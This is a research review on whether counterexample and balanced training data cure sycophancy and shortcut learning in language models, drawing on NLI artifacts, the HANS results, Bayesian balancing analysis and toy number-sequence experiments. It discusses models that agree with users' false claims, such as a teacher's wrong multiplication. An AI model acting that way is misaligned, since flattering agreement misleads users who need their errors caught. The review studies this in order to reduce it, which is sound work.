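# Does counterexample data teach models to judge truth, or only new surface cues?

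## What counterexample data is and why the question arises

Language models often agree with the user whether or not the user is right, which researchers call sycophancy. To break this habit, a developer can write a few thousand new prompts in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, make the user right in half of them, and train the model to give the correct verdict each time. Always agreeing gives the wrong answer on half the prompts, so the training discourages it. Wei and colleagues at Google trained models on similar data in 2023. The prompts in which the user is wrong are counterexample data, meaning examples where a cue the model relies on gives the wrong answer.

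Suppose one of the prompts reads, "I teach mathematics, and I believe that 17 times 6 is 112. Do you agree?" The right reply is no, since the product is 102. After enough training the model gets all such prompts right. It may have learned to check what users claim, or it may have learned to check claims only when the input looks like the training prompts, with a self-introduction, a bare claim and "Do you agree?" at the end, and still agree everywhere else. Because half the claims in the data are true and half are false, always contradicting the user, like always agreeing, fails half the time. The even split therefore rules out a model that contradicts everybody, but not one that checks claims only in prompts of this form.

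Both models get the same score on the training prompts and on any test the developer builds the same way. They behave differently when a user asks for help with an essay whose third paragraph gives the wrong date for a treaty.

### The terms, on the same example

The training in this case is *fine-tuning*, further training of an already capable model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The user's opinion is a *cue*, a surface property of the input that correlates with the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. People are mostly correct about what they assert, so agreeing with them usually gives the right answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a blunter example, the line "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C", which draws models towards C whether or not C is correct. The *target feature* is the property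 that determines the right answer, here whether the claim is true.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the cue in place of the target feature. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) lists "agree with the user" and "prefer option A" among the rules that lower a model's error in training and cause mistakes in use. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adopts an older definition, under which a shortcut does well on test data from the same source as the training data and fails on data from elsewhere. An ordinary test set is a random slice of the same collection as the training data, so it will miss the shortcut.

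Developers rarely write thousands of prompts by hand. They use a *template*, a fixed sentence frame with slots that a program fills, such as "I am a [job] and I believe that [claim]. Do you agree?" Fifty jobs and two hundred claims make ten thousand prompts, but they all share the same frame, which can itself become a cue.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, created that situation deliberately. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 factual statements and gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern, so statements about countries always used one pattern and statements about genres another. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with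 their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, as if it had answered "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" Because the researchers planted the link between pattern and subject, these results show that fine-tuning can produce this dependence, but not how often it does. They also found signs of the same dependence in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o.

Attempts to prevent this often use two kinds of altered example. A *counterfactual edit* is a small change to one property of an example that leaves the rest as it was. Changing 112 to 102 in the teacher's prompt flips the right reply from no to yes, while the job, the expressed belief and the frame are unchanged. A *paraphrase* rewords the example without changing its meaning, so the right answer stays the same. For example, the right answer to "As a maths teacher I'd say six seventeens make 112, wouldn't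 you?" is still no.

Edits that flip the correct answer show a model which differences should change its answer, while paraphrases show it which differences to ignore. Neither is enough alone, since a model that replies "no" to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. And if the editors always make a true claim false by inserting "not", a model can answer every edited pair correctly just by looking for that word.

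Usage varies on one point. Matton and colleagues apply counterfactual edits to the cue and not to the claim. In their example the task is to tell a person's occupation from a biography, the cue is gender, and the edit swaps names and pronouns while the job description stays the same, so the right answer does not change either. The property they want is *invariance*: the same answer when only something irrelevant to it changes. They make this exact. Call the content that bears on the answer X_Y, the cue S and the answer Y. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its expected error stays the same however strongly S and Y go together in the data, and the best such predictor is

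P(Y = 1 | X_Y),

the probability of the answer given the relevant content alone. For the sycophantic model that would be the probability that the claim is true, whatever the user thinks of it. The definition assumes that content and cue come apart cleanly. With pronouns in a biography they nearly do. With the wording of a question, which carries its meaning, the separation is a good deal harder.

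### Natural language inference and its giveaway words

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts in language models comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The two largest collections in the late 2010s were SNLI, which used image captions as premises, and MultiNLI (also called MNLI), which drew on fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. For both, paid workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one set from SNLI, whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

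- Entailment: the dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- Contradiction: she is "not taking money" for the sticks.

A reader can guess the labels in SNLI fairly well without seeing the premise. Workers in a hurry wrote contradictions by adding a negation, neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a reason, and entailed ones by making something vaguer. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample entailment contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", which were both among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in the dataset.

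The worry about counterexample data starts from experiments on systems that are now long obsolete. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The task has no answer without the premise, but the classifier still labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it labelled 52 to 54% correctly, compared with 35%.

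They then split the test sets into items that this classifier got right and items it got wrong, and ran full NLI systems on both. The best system scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. Since 73% is far above the third expected from guessing, the full systems were not relying on giveaway words alone, but the overall score of 86.5% overstated their ability.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten NLI datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69%, against 34% for the baseline. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6%. It did no better than the baseline on a dataset about resolving pronouns, so the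 flaw came from how people had built particular datasets, not from the task. Poliak and colleagues argued that inference, however defined, should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

### Word overlap and HANS

Besides giveaway words in the hypothesis, a model can use the relation between the hypothesis and its premise as a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to predict entailment when the two sentences share words.

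McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this directly. They described three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before:

- *Lexical overlap*: the premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
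- *Constituent*: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The overlap rule usually gives the right answer on MNLI's training data, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. They therefore built HANS, a *challenge set*, meaning a test on which a particular shortcut is bound to fail. For each version of the rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly be the subject of any verb, so a model could not succeed just by knowing, for example, that students read books and not the reverse.

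BERT, Google's language model and then the state of the art, scored 84% on MNLI's own test after training on MNLI. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs where overlap and entailment agree, but only 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions on the pairs where they disagree. Guessing would have given 50%, so a score of 4% means the model applied the wrong rule almost every time.

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's errors on HANS mostly to its training data. Earlier work had found BERT good at grammatical tasks that require telling subject from object, but the training data did too little to make the model use that ability. HANS is also harder than MNLI, and crowd workers averaged 76% on it. However, they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the rest (77%), so they don't appear to have equated overlap with entailment.

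Later work has replicated the result for BERT, but only partly for its successors. *UNMASK* (2026) repeats the test with ordinarily trained BERT models and finds scores at least as low as the original ones, though the overlap figure varied widely across its three training runs. Yuan and colleagues tested chat models from 2023 and 2024 on HANS items without training them on the task.

| Accuracy (%) where the rule gives the wrong answer | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
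|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, McCoy and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT, *UNMASK* | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, Yuan and colleagues | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4, Yuan and colleagues | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4 mostly no longer relied on the overlap rule, but other cues still affected its answers. Yuan and colleagues added a trivially true clause, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. This doesn't change the correct answer, yet GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

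Current models still show traces of these shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from 368 newly written items. All eight models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on items in MNLI's style (50 to 75%) than on items without the usual cues (37 to 57%). With the nouns left in, the models scored 93 to 98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw the inference without the cues.

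### Why adding counterexamples may not settle it

If a model learns a shortcut because too few training examples contradict it, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. McCoy and colleagues did so, with large gains on HANS. But the NLI papers also give reasons to doubt that such examples teach more than new surface cues. Of the 261 examples in MNLI that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can label those correctly by learning that a negation in the premise signals contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Gururangan and colleagues saw a similar problem with deleting examples. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, "no" then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new cue against contradiction.

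Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, turned this doubt into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that counterexamples will lead a model to unlearn the cue but not necessarily to adopt the target feature. A test built around the old cue will show improvement either way, so the difference is easy to miss.

### What would count as judging truth

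Here, a model judges truth if its answers stay right when the wording, the topic and the cue all change. The model that has learned to correct the mathematics teacher should also correct her in a *held-out phrasing*, which is a wording, format or template that the developer kept out of training and used only for testing. It should correct a wrong date as readily as a multiplication error. It should also keep to the right answer whether the pressure comes from an opening "I believe", a quoted professor or the user's third complaint in a row. The answers must be right and not just consistent, because otherwise a model that always says "no" would pass.

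Averages can hide failures of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups simple tasks into families of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if all four attempts at each of its four prompts succeeded. That drop does not measure sensitivity to wording alone, because it includes inconsistency between repeated attempts, some variants have a different right answer, and most of the errors across all the models tested came from reading images. Counting by family is still useful here, because a model that corrects the teacher in three wordings and agrees with her in the fourth has not learned to check the claim.

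This is a standard for behaviour. A model might meet it because something inside it tracks whether claims are true, or because it has learned enough narrow rules to pass every test anyone has tried. Only measurements inside the model could distinguish these two explanations.

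## What theory says counterexamples can and cannot remove

Counterexample data changes how often a cue appears with each correct answer, which a developer can count. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, these counts determine how far the cue moves the model's answer, and that the cue has no effect when it appears equally often with each correct answer.

### How balance removes a cue

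Take a model that must say whether a claim is true, and let the cue be whether the user endorses the claim or rejects it. As before, S stands for the cue and X_Y for the relevant content. Y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the claim is true, given both content and cue:

P(Y=1 | X_Y, S) / P(Y=0 | X_Y, S) = [P(Y=1 | X_Y) / P(Y=0 | X_Y)] × [P(S | Y=1) / P(S | Y=0)]

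The first bracket holds the odds from the content alone, which are the odds of the ideal predictor. The second bracket depends only on the cue. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the model = log-odds of the ideal predictor + λ(S), where λ(S) = log [P(S | Y=1) / P(S | Y=0)]

If the cue is equally common under both labels, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model answers as the ideal predictor would.

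Suppose users in the training data endorse 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. An endorsement then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Take a claim that looks 30% likely to be true on its content. With an endorsement the probability rises to 56%, so the model calls the claim true, and with a rejection it falls to 6%. Now let the developer add counterexamples until users endorse 50% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. Both multipliers become 1, and the claim stays at 30% whatever the user thinks. (The 50% is not essential. Endorsing 80% of each would do as well.)

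A user's endorsement changes the estimated probability that a claim is true less when the content is clear. If a claim looks 1% likely to be true, endorsement raises that only to 3%, so a model that fitted this formula would defer to users mainly where it was unsure.

The derivation needs four assumptions.

- The label shapes the content, the cue shapes other parts of the text, and among claims with the same label the two are independent. This fails if users mostly endorse the false claims that sound plausible.
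- Each value of the cue occurs with each label. If no user in the data ever endorsed a false claim, the ratio would have a zero in it and λ would be infinite.
- An edit can change the cue and leave the content alone, and the edited text is still something the training data could have contained.
- The model has learned the probabilities in the training data exactly.

Together these limit the result to inputs like the training data, so the formula makes no prediction for a prompt in a format that the training data could not have contained.

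### Averaging over edits, compared with balanced training

The same formula suggests a way to remove a cue without retraining. For each input, an editing program writes one version per value of the cue, the model scores each version, and the final answer is a weighted average of the scores. Matton and colleagues prove that with fixed weights, such as equal ones, this average ranks examples from least to most likely to be true in the same order as the ideal predictor, although the probabilities may be inaccurate.

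They tested it on a sycophancy task. Six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters graded solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". In the most lopsided training set, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones were followed by an opinion that they were incorrect. The test set reversed those proportions. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The columns show the share of incorrect solutions in training that were followed by the opinion "incorrect". At 50%, the opinion had no link to whether the solution was correct.

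| AUROC with the opinions reversed at test | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.077 |
| The same models, averaged equally over edits | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.791 |

Averaging at test time matches balanced training until the cue becomes very strong. In theory, the two should also match at 95%. The most likely reason for the gap is that a model can get almost all its training answers from such a reliable opinion, and so learns less about the mathematics. Averaging at test time can't make up for that. This favours counterexamples in training, though not in every setting. When the researchers trained the models to predict the whole text rather than only the verdict, averaging with each edit weighted by its probability under the model reached 0.745, against 0.688 for balanced training. In a second task,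 telling attorneys from paralegals with gender as the cue, equal averaging and balanced training tied at 0.945 when the models learned only the verdict.

The balanced models also scored about the same whether the opinions in the test opposed the truth, followed it or were unrelated to it (0.791, 0.786 and 0.788). Balancing therefore did nearly what the formula predicts, but every test used the same three opinion sentences in the same place, so this result covers only that format.

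### Rules that fit balanced data equally well

We can extend the mathematics teacher example by adding users who reject a claim. The template is now "I am a [job] and I believe [or do not believe] that [claim]. Is the claim true?" Half the claims are true, and users endorse half of the true claims and half of the false ones. The table shows how four rules score on this data and on some possible tests.

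| Accuracy (%) | All training data | False claims the user endorses, training template | True claims, training template | False claims the user endorses, new template | All four kinds, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge the claim in the training template, follow the user elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always disagree (call every claim false) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
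| Contradict the user | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Balance penalizes the bottom two rules, which fail on half the training data. The top two have the same training loss, and ten times as many prompts from the same template would leave them tied. A check for leftover cues wouldn't find anything wrong either, because the template appears with every claim, true or false, so its own λ is zero. The template carries no information about the answer, but a model could still use it to decide when to work the answer out. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two rules a network learns.

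A common test for sycophancy presents false claims that the user endorses and counts how often the model objects. In the training template, all four rules score 100%. In a new template, the rule that follows the user outside the training template fails, but judging the claim, always disagreeing and contradicting the user all still score 100%. If the test also includes true claims that the user endorses, only judging the claim passes, because always disagreeing and contradicting the user both get the true claims wrong.

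### Counterfactual invariance

Balance is a property of a dataset. What a developer wants is a property of the model, and Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give it an exact form. Let Z be something that should not matter, such as the user's opinion, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor, f, gives the same output for every version of the text:

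f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary data contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out what pattern an invariant predictor must show across a dataset, and penalise the model during training when it departs from that pattern. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

When the label causes the text, as when a critic's rating of a film shapes the review, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The example of the user's opinion shows why the comparison must be made within a label. If half of all claims are true, the earlier figures imply that 75% of the claims the user endorses are true, but only 12.5% of those the user rejects. A perfect judge therefore says "true" six times as often for endorsed claims, and a penalty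 for any difference in these overall rates would push it into error. Among true claims alone, or false claims alone, the judge's verdicts don't vary with the user's opinion.

Matters differ where the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose Z is how favourable the review is, and books attract both kind reviews and generous voters. An invariant predictor that looks only at the quality of the writing should now be independent of Z overall. Comparing within a label would go wrong here. Among reviews with many votes, a badly written one probably owes its votes to being about a book, and so is probably favourable. Quality and favour become linked inside that group even though neither affects the other, and the penalty would punish a predictor that had done nothing wrong. (If the link between Z and the label comes from how someone selected the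 examples, and not from a common cause such as product type, the comparison within labels can be right in this case too.)

The choice of penalty mattered in practice. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, then swapped positive and negative adjectives to see whether its predictions changed. On data where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty left the model more sensitive to the swaps than no penalty did. They also used MNLI, the inference dataset in which negation words predict contradiction. The label caused the text there too, because workers wrote sentences to fit a given label. The matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with a mild loss in overall accuracy, while the mismatched penalty brought no improvement.

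In balanced data, half the endorsed claims and half the rejected ones are true, which removes the conflict between the two patterns for a perfect judge. But balancing can't safely replace thinking about causes. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted link in the causal graph, and that it can interfere with training penalties.

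Showing these patterns doesn't establish that a model judges truth, for two reasons. First, every invariant predictor shows the pattern, but a predictor can show it without being invariant, because the pattern concerns whole groups of examples. An opinion could raise the scores of some claims and lower those of others without changing the group's overall scores. Second, the guarantee for invariant predictors is limited. Under conditions given by Veitch and colleagues, the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant one when the link between cue and label grows, shrinks or reverses. This covers a new population of users with different error rates, but not a new way of writing prompts.

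Researchers now train language models for invariance directly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether that difference changes what a correct answer requires, and trained for consistency only where it does not. The method reduced the differences between answers within each pair and preserved answer quality, but someone still had to decide for each pair whether race or gender should affect the answer.

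### Every word as a possible cue

A developer can name a user's opinion as a cue in advance, but most cues in text are less obvious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it could be negated or sarcastic. The paper calls a task a competency problem if, with two labels, p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every single feature x_i, so that all the information about the label lies in how words combine.

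Real datasets drift away from this standard because people write them. Gardner and colleagues model the drift as a habit of discarding. If a writer throws out a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the less expected label, the word's share of the expected label becomes

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.2, that share is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data from the same writers leaves the share at 55.6% and only strengthens the evidence for it. Over 100 examples the deviation is about one standard error and looks like noise, but over 10,000 it is eleven standard errors. Models pick up such slight deviations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. The words most strongly associated with each label, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near", raised the model's probability for that label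 by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the words least associated with it.

Counterexamples can introduce biases of their own, because the people and programs that write them also follow habitual patterns. Gardner and colleagues examine when small edits to existing examples would remove all bias. Under strong independence assumptions, if the original data was biased, this happens only when the edits flip every feature of every example, which makes no sense for language, or when, for each word, they change the right answer half the time.

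Suppose 60% of reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and editors reverse the verdict of every review by changing some other word. Only 40% of the edited reviews containing "amazing" are then positive. When the originals and edits are combined, the figure is 50%, so "amazing" no longer predicts the verdict. The correlation doesn't cancel for a word that editors repeatedly insert, such as the "not" that makes true claims false.

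Gardner and colleagues compared human edits to a set of yes-or-no questions and a set of film reviews. In the questions, edits changed the answer a little under half the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited versions was still detectably associated with one answer. In the reviews, every edit changed the verdict, and the edited versions had about as many words associated with one verdict as the originals. Gardner and colleagues treat their result only as guidance, because no human editing meets its independence assumptions. A developer can still apply it by mixing edits that flip the answer with rewordings that keep it, in about equal numbers, and then counting how often each word appears with each answer.

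### How much balance is possible, and how much is useful

Balancing every word across labels does not stop a model from relying on surface cues. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still label all four reviews correctly by memorising pairs of words, but it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

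Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be positive as often as negative, and a model would then learn nothing from the four reviews. In general, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing can remove every misleading pattern and keep enough of the useful ones. The rule tied to a template also depends on a combination, that of template and content, so it survives any balancing of templates and content separately.

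Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted training examples to balance thousands of single words across labels at once, then trained new models on the reweighted data. Evidence of the old word biases weakened but stayed very strong on two of the three datasets, and correlations between word pairs and labels got worse on all three. On SNLI, the average imbalance of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

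The result is weaker evidence against counterexamples than it looks. The weights removed only about 30% of the single-word imbalance in SNLI, so some bias was likely to remain. However, strong evidence of bias also remained in a set of duplicate questions, where the weights removed about 70%. The test also detects bias without measuring its size. Finally, reweighting cannot add variety to the data. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, so balancing it would require giving those 13 two thirds of the total weight of examples containing the word. Serrano and colleagues suggest this lack of variety as one cause of the remaining bias, and newly written counterexamples could add that variety.

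Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balance is undesirable even where it is possible. Much of what people know consists of default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on a dataset that balanced these away would have no defaults to use when the context gives little information. The sycophancy experiment by Matton and colleagues measures a loss of this kind. When opinions at test followed the truth as they had in training, the models with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.964 and those with balanced training scored 0.786. The opinion was real evidence, and balancing taught the models to ignore it. Ignoring it is still right for a user who wants her own work checked, because a model that repeats her opinion can't help her find her mistakes.

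Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some misleading correlations and helps models generalise, but they object to the goal of removing all of them. They would prefer training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) makes a similar argument in reply to Gardner and colleagues. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change a review's label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, yet counting words and labels can't distinguish the two correlations. Conversely, no word in the four balanced reviews predicts the label, but changing "very" to "not" reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

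Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use this to predict when balancing will work. Some cues are irrelevant, so changing them never changes the right answer. Others are necessary but not sufficient for finding it, like "not", which a reader has to interpret together with the words around it. For one cue of each kind, they built a balanced set, trained a model on examples with one value of the cue, and tested it on examples with the other. When the cue was a pair of exclamation marks, accuracy hardly changed. When it was word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in training. The test is harsh because the model never saw the other group in training, but the exclamation-mark model was tested under the same conditions.

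By this account, a user's opinion about a multiplication is easy to correct for because it has no bearing on the product. Balancing it in the training data should work wherever the prompts resemble that data. The words of the claim itself are harder to correct for. Making "not" equally common in true and false claims stops a model from treating it as a sign of falsehood, but the model learns how "not" changes a sentence's meaning only from examples that use it in many different ways.

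## Toy experiments where the right rule is known

Many features in real data predict the answer at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is using. In a toy experiment, the researcher writes the data with one cue and one target feature, and can then make the two predict different answers. Jha and colleagues built one to test their hypothesis that counterexamples make a model stop using the cue without starting to use the target feature.

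### Two types of counterexample

The model reads a sequence of ten numbers and labels it 1 or 0. The cue is the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. In one version of the task, the target feature is that the sequence begins with the same number twice. The table shows the four possible kinds of sequence, shortened to five numbers, and matches each to an equivalent claim that a user endorses or rejects.

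| Kind | Example | Right label | Equivalent for user opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 7 2 31 9 | 1 | True claim, user endorses it |
| Neither | 7 4 15 31 9 | 0 | False claim, user rejects it |
| Cue-only | 7 4 2 31 9 | 0 | False claim, user endorses it |
| Target-only | 7 7 15 31 9 | 1 | True claim, user rejects it |

Training began with 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so a model could label all of them correctly by looking for a 2. There are two types of counterexample: sequences with only the cue and sequences with only the target feature. In language inference, cue-only counterexamples are much easier to produce. A template can generate any number of sentence pairs that share words without entailment, but someone probably has to write the entailed sentences that share no words with their premise. Most applied work up to 2020 therefore added just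 the cue-only type. With user opinions, a program can produce both types.

Jha and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples of each type, using either none or between 10 and 100,000, and trained models on every combination. With four target features and about three runs per setting, this came to 1,191 models. Each was a recurrent network with about 13 million parameters and random starting weights. The test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing that "7 7" goes with label 1. The researchers measured accuracy separately on each of the four kinds of sequence. A model that relies only on whether a 2 is present scores 100% on "both" and "neither", and 0% on the two types of counterexample.

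They then estimated how the number of counterexamples affected accuracy, controlling for training set size and label balance. The coefficients are in standardised units, so they are comparable with each other but aren't percentage points.

| Effect of adding more | On cue-only accuracy | On target-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Target-only counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.46 |

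Cue-only counterexamples improved the models' accuracy on cue-only cases but, averaged across four quite different tasks, not on target-only cases. They did raise target-only accuracy for two targets of intermediate difficulty, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.16, a third or less of their effect on cue-only accuracy. For the hardest target, they didn't raise target-only accuracy at all.

One reason for the asymmetry is that cue-only counterexamples also fit the rule "label 1 if the sequence has the target feature *and* contains a 2". This rule is right on every "both", "neither" and cue-only sequence and wrong on every target-only one. For the harder targets, some models reached perfect accuracy on the other three kinds while target-only accuracy stayed low, as they would if they had learned this rule. With user opinions, a similar model would correct a teacher who believes 17 times 6 is 112,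 but agree with a teacher who wrongly doubts that it is 102.

### Small numbers of counterexamples

The first target-only counterexamples changed the models' behaviour without making them use the target. Target-only and "neither" sequences both lack a 2, so a model that looks only for a 2 can't tell them apart. If it labels more target-only sequences 1, it must mislabel equally many "neither" sequences. Accuracy followed this pattern up to about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1% of the training data. The models were still relying on the cue, but moving from "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1".

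Beyond that point, accuracy on all four kinds rose together, which no rule based on the 2 alone can produce. Testing just the target-only sequences would have shown improvement throughout. Cue-only counterexamples produced a similar but noisier pattern. Because the initial training set was always the same size, the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold is 1% of the data or 2,000 examples.

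### How easily a model can extract a feature

The four targets differ in *ease of extraction*, which is how easily a model can learn to detect the feature in its input. Jha and colleagues measured this with minimum description length. A classifier learns to detect the feature from successive blocks of examples, predicting each block's labels before seeing them. Each label adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The total is low for a feature that the classifier learns quickly.

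*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) repeated the number task with a slightly different network and measured the same four targets.

| Target feature | Bits, Jha and colleagues | Bits, Lovering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 280 | 290 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 80,000 | 176,000 |
| First and last numbers match | 120,000 | 398,000 |
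| Repeated neighbours anywhere | 250,000 | 242,000 |

The last two swap places, so the measure depends on details of the network and training. The gap between the first target and the others is much larger than these differences. Finding a 1 is as easy as finding a 2, and models learned to use the 1 even when sequences with both features outnumbered cue-only counterexamples by 10,000 to one.

Balancing the training data was not enough to teach models the repeated-neighbours rule. In Jha and colleagues' balanced training sets, sequences containing a 2 were labelled 1 exactly as often as 0. The models mostly stopped relying on the 2, but their answers still depended only weakly on repeated neighbours. The same kind of network could detect repeated neighbours, with an error rate below 7.5% when trained on that feature alone. Balance removes the benefit of using the cue but doesn't make the target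 easier to learn. Jha and colleagues suggest that the models turned to other patterns, such as particular pairs of numbers, which worked in training but not on the new numbers in the test. The models appeared to learn the right rule only when the training data included very many examples with repeated neighbours but no 2.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a model will use: how easy the target is to extract relative to the cue, and the share of cue-only counterexamples in training. They tested this by having pretrained language models, including BERT, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), T5 and GPT-2, judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Each of 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a cue. In one, the target was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound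 the handyman" has both, and changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement, which makes the sentence a cue-only counterexample.

For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the target was relative to the cue, the smaller that share, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the target was easier than the cue, models often needed no counterexamples. These tests left out sentences with the target but not the cue, which were hard to construct, so a model that accepted only sentences with both would have passed.

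Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, did test that case. They trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, scoring the text it wrote, to continue film reviews positively when a target feature was present and negatively otherwise. All the counterexamples were cue-only. Harder targets again needed more of them, with three of the tasks needing 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. On target-only prompts, more counterexamples helped when the target was a numerical rating above six, but they didn't reliably help in most of the other tasks. In one task with a hard target and many counterexamples, the model wrote negative text even when both features were present, much like the rule from the previous section that calls every claim false.

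### Why the amount of data matters

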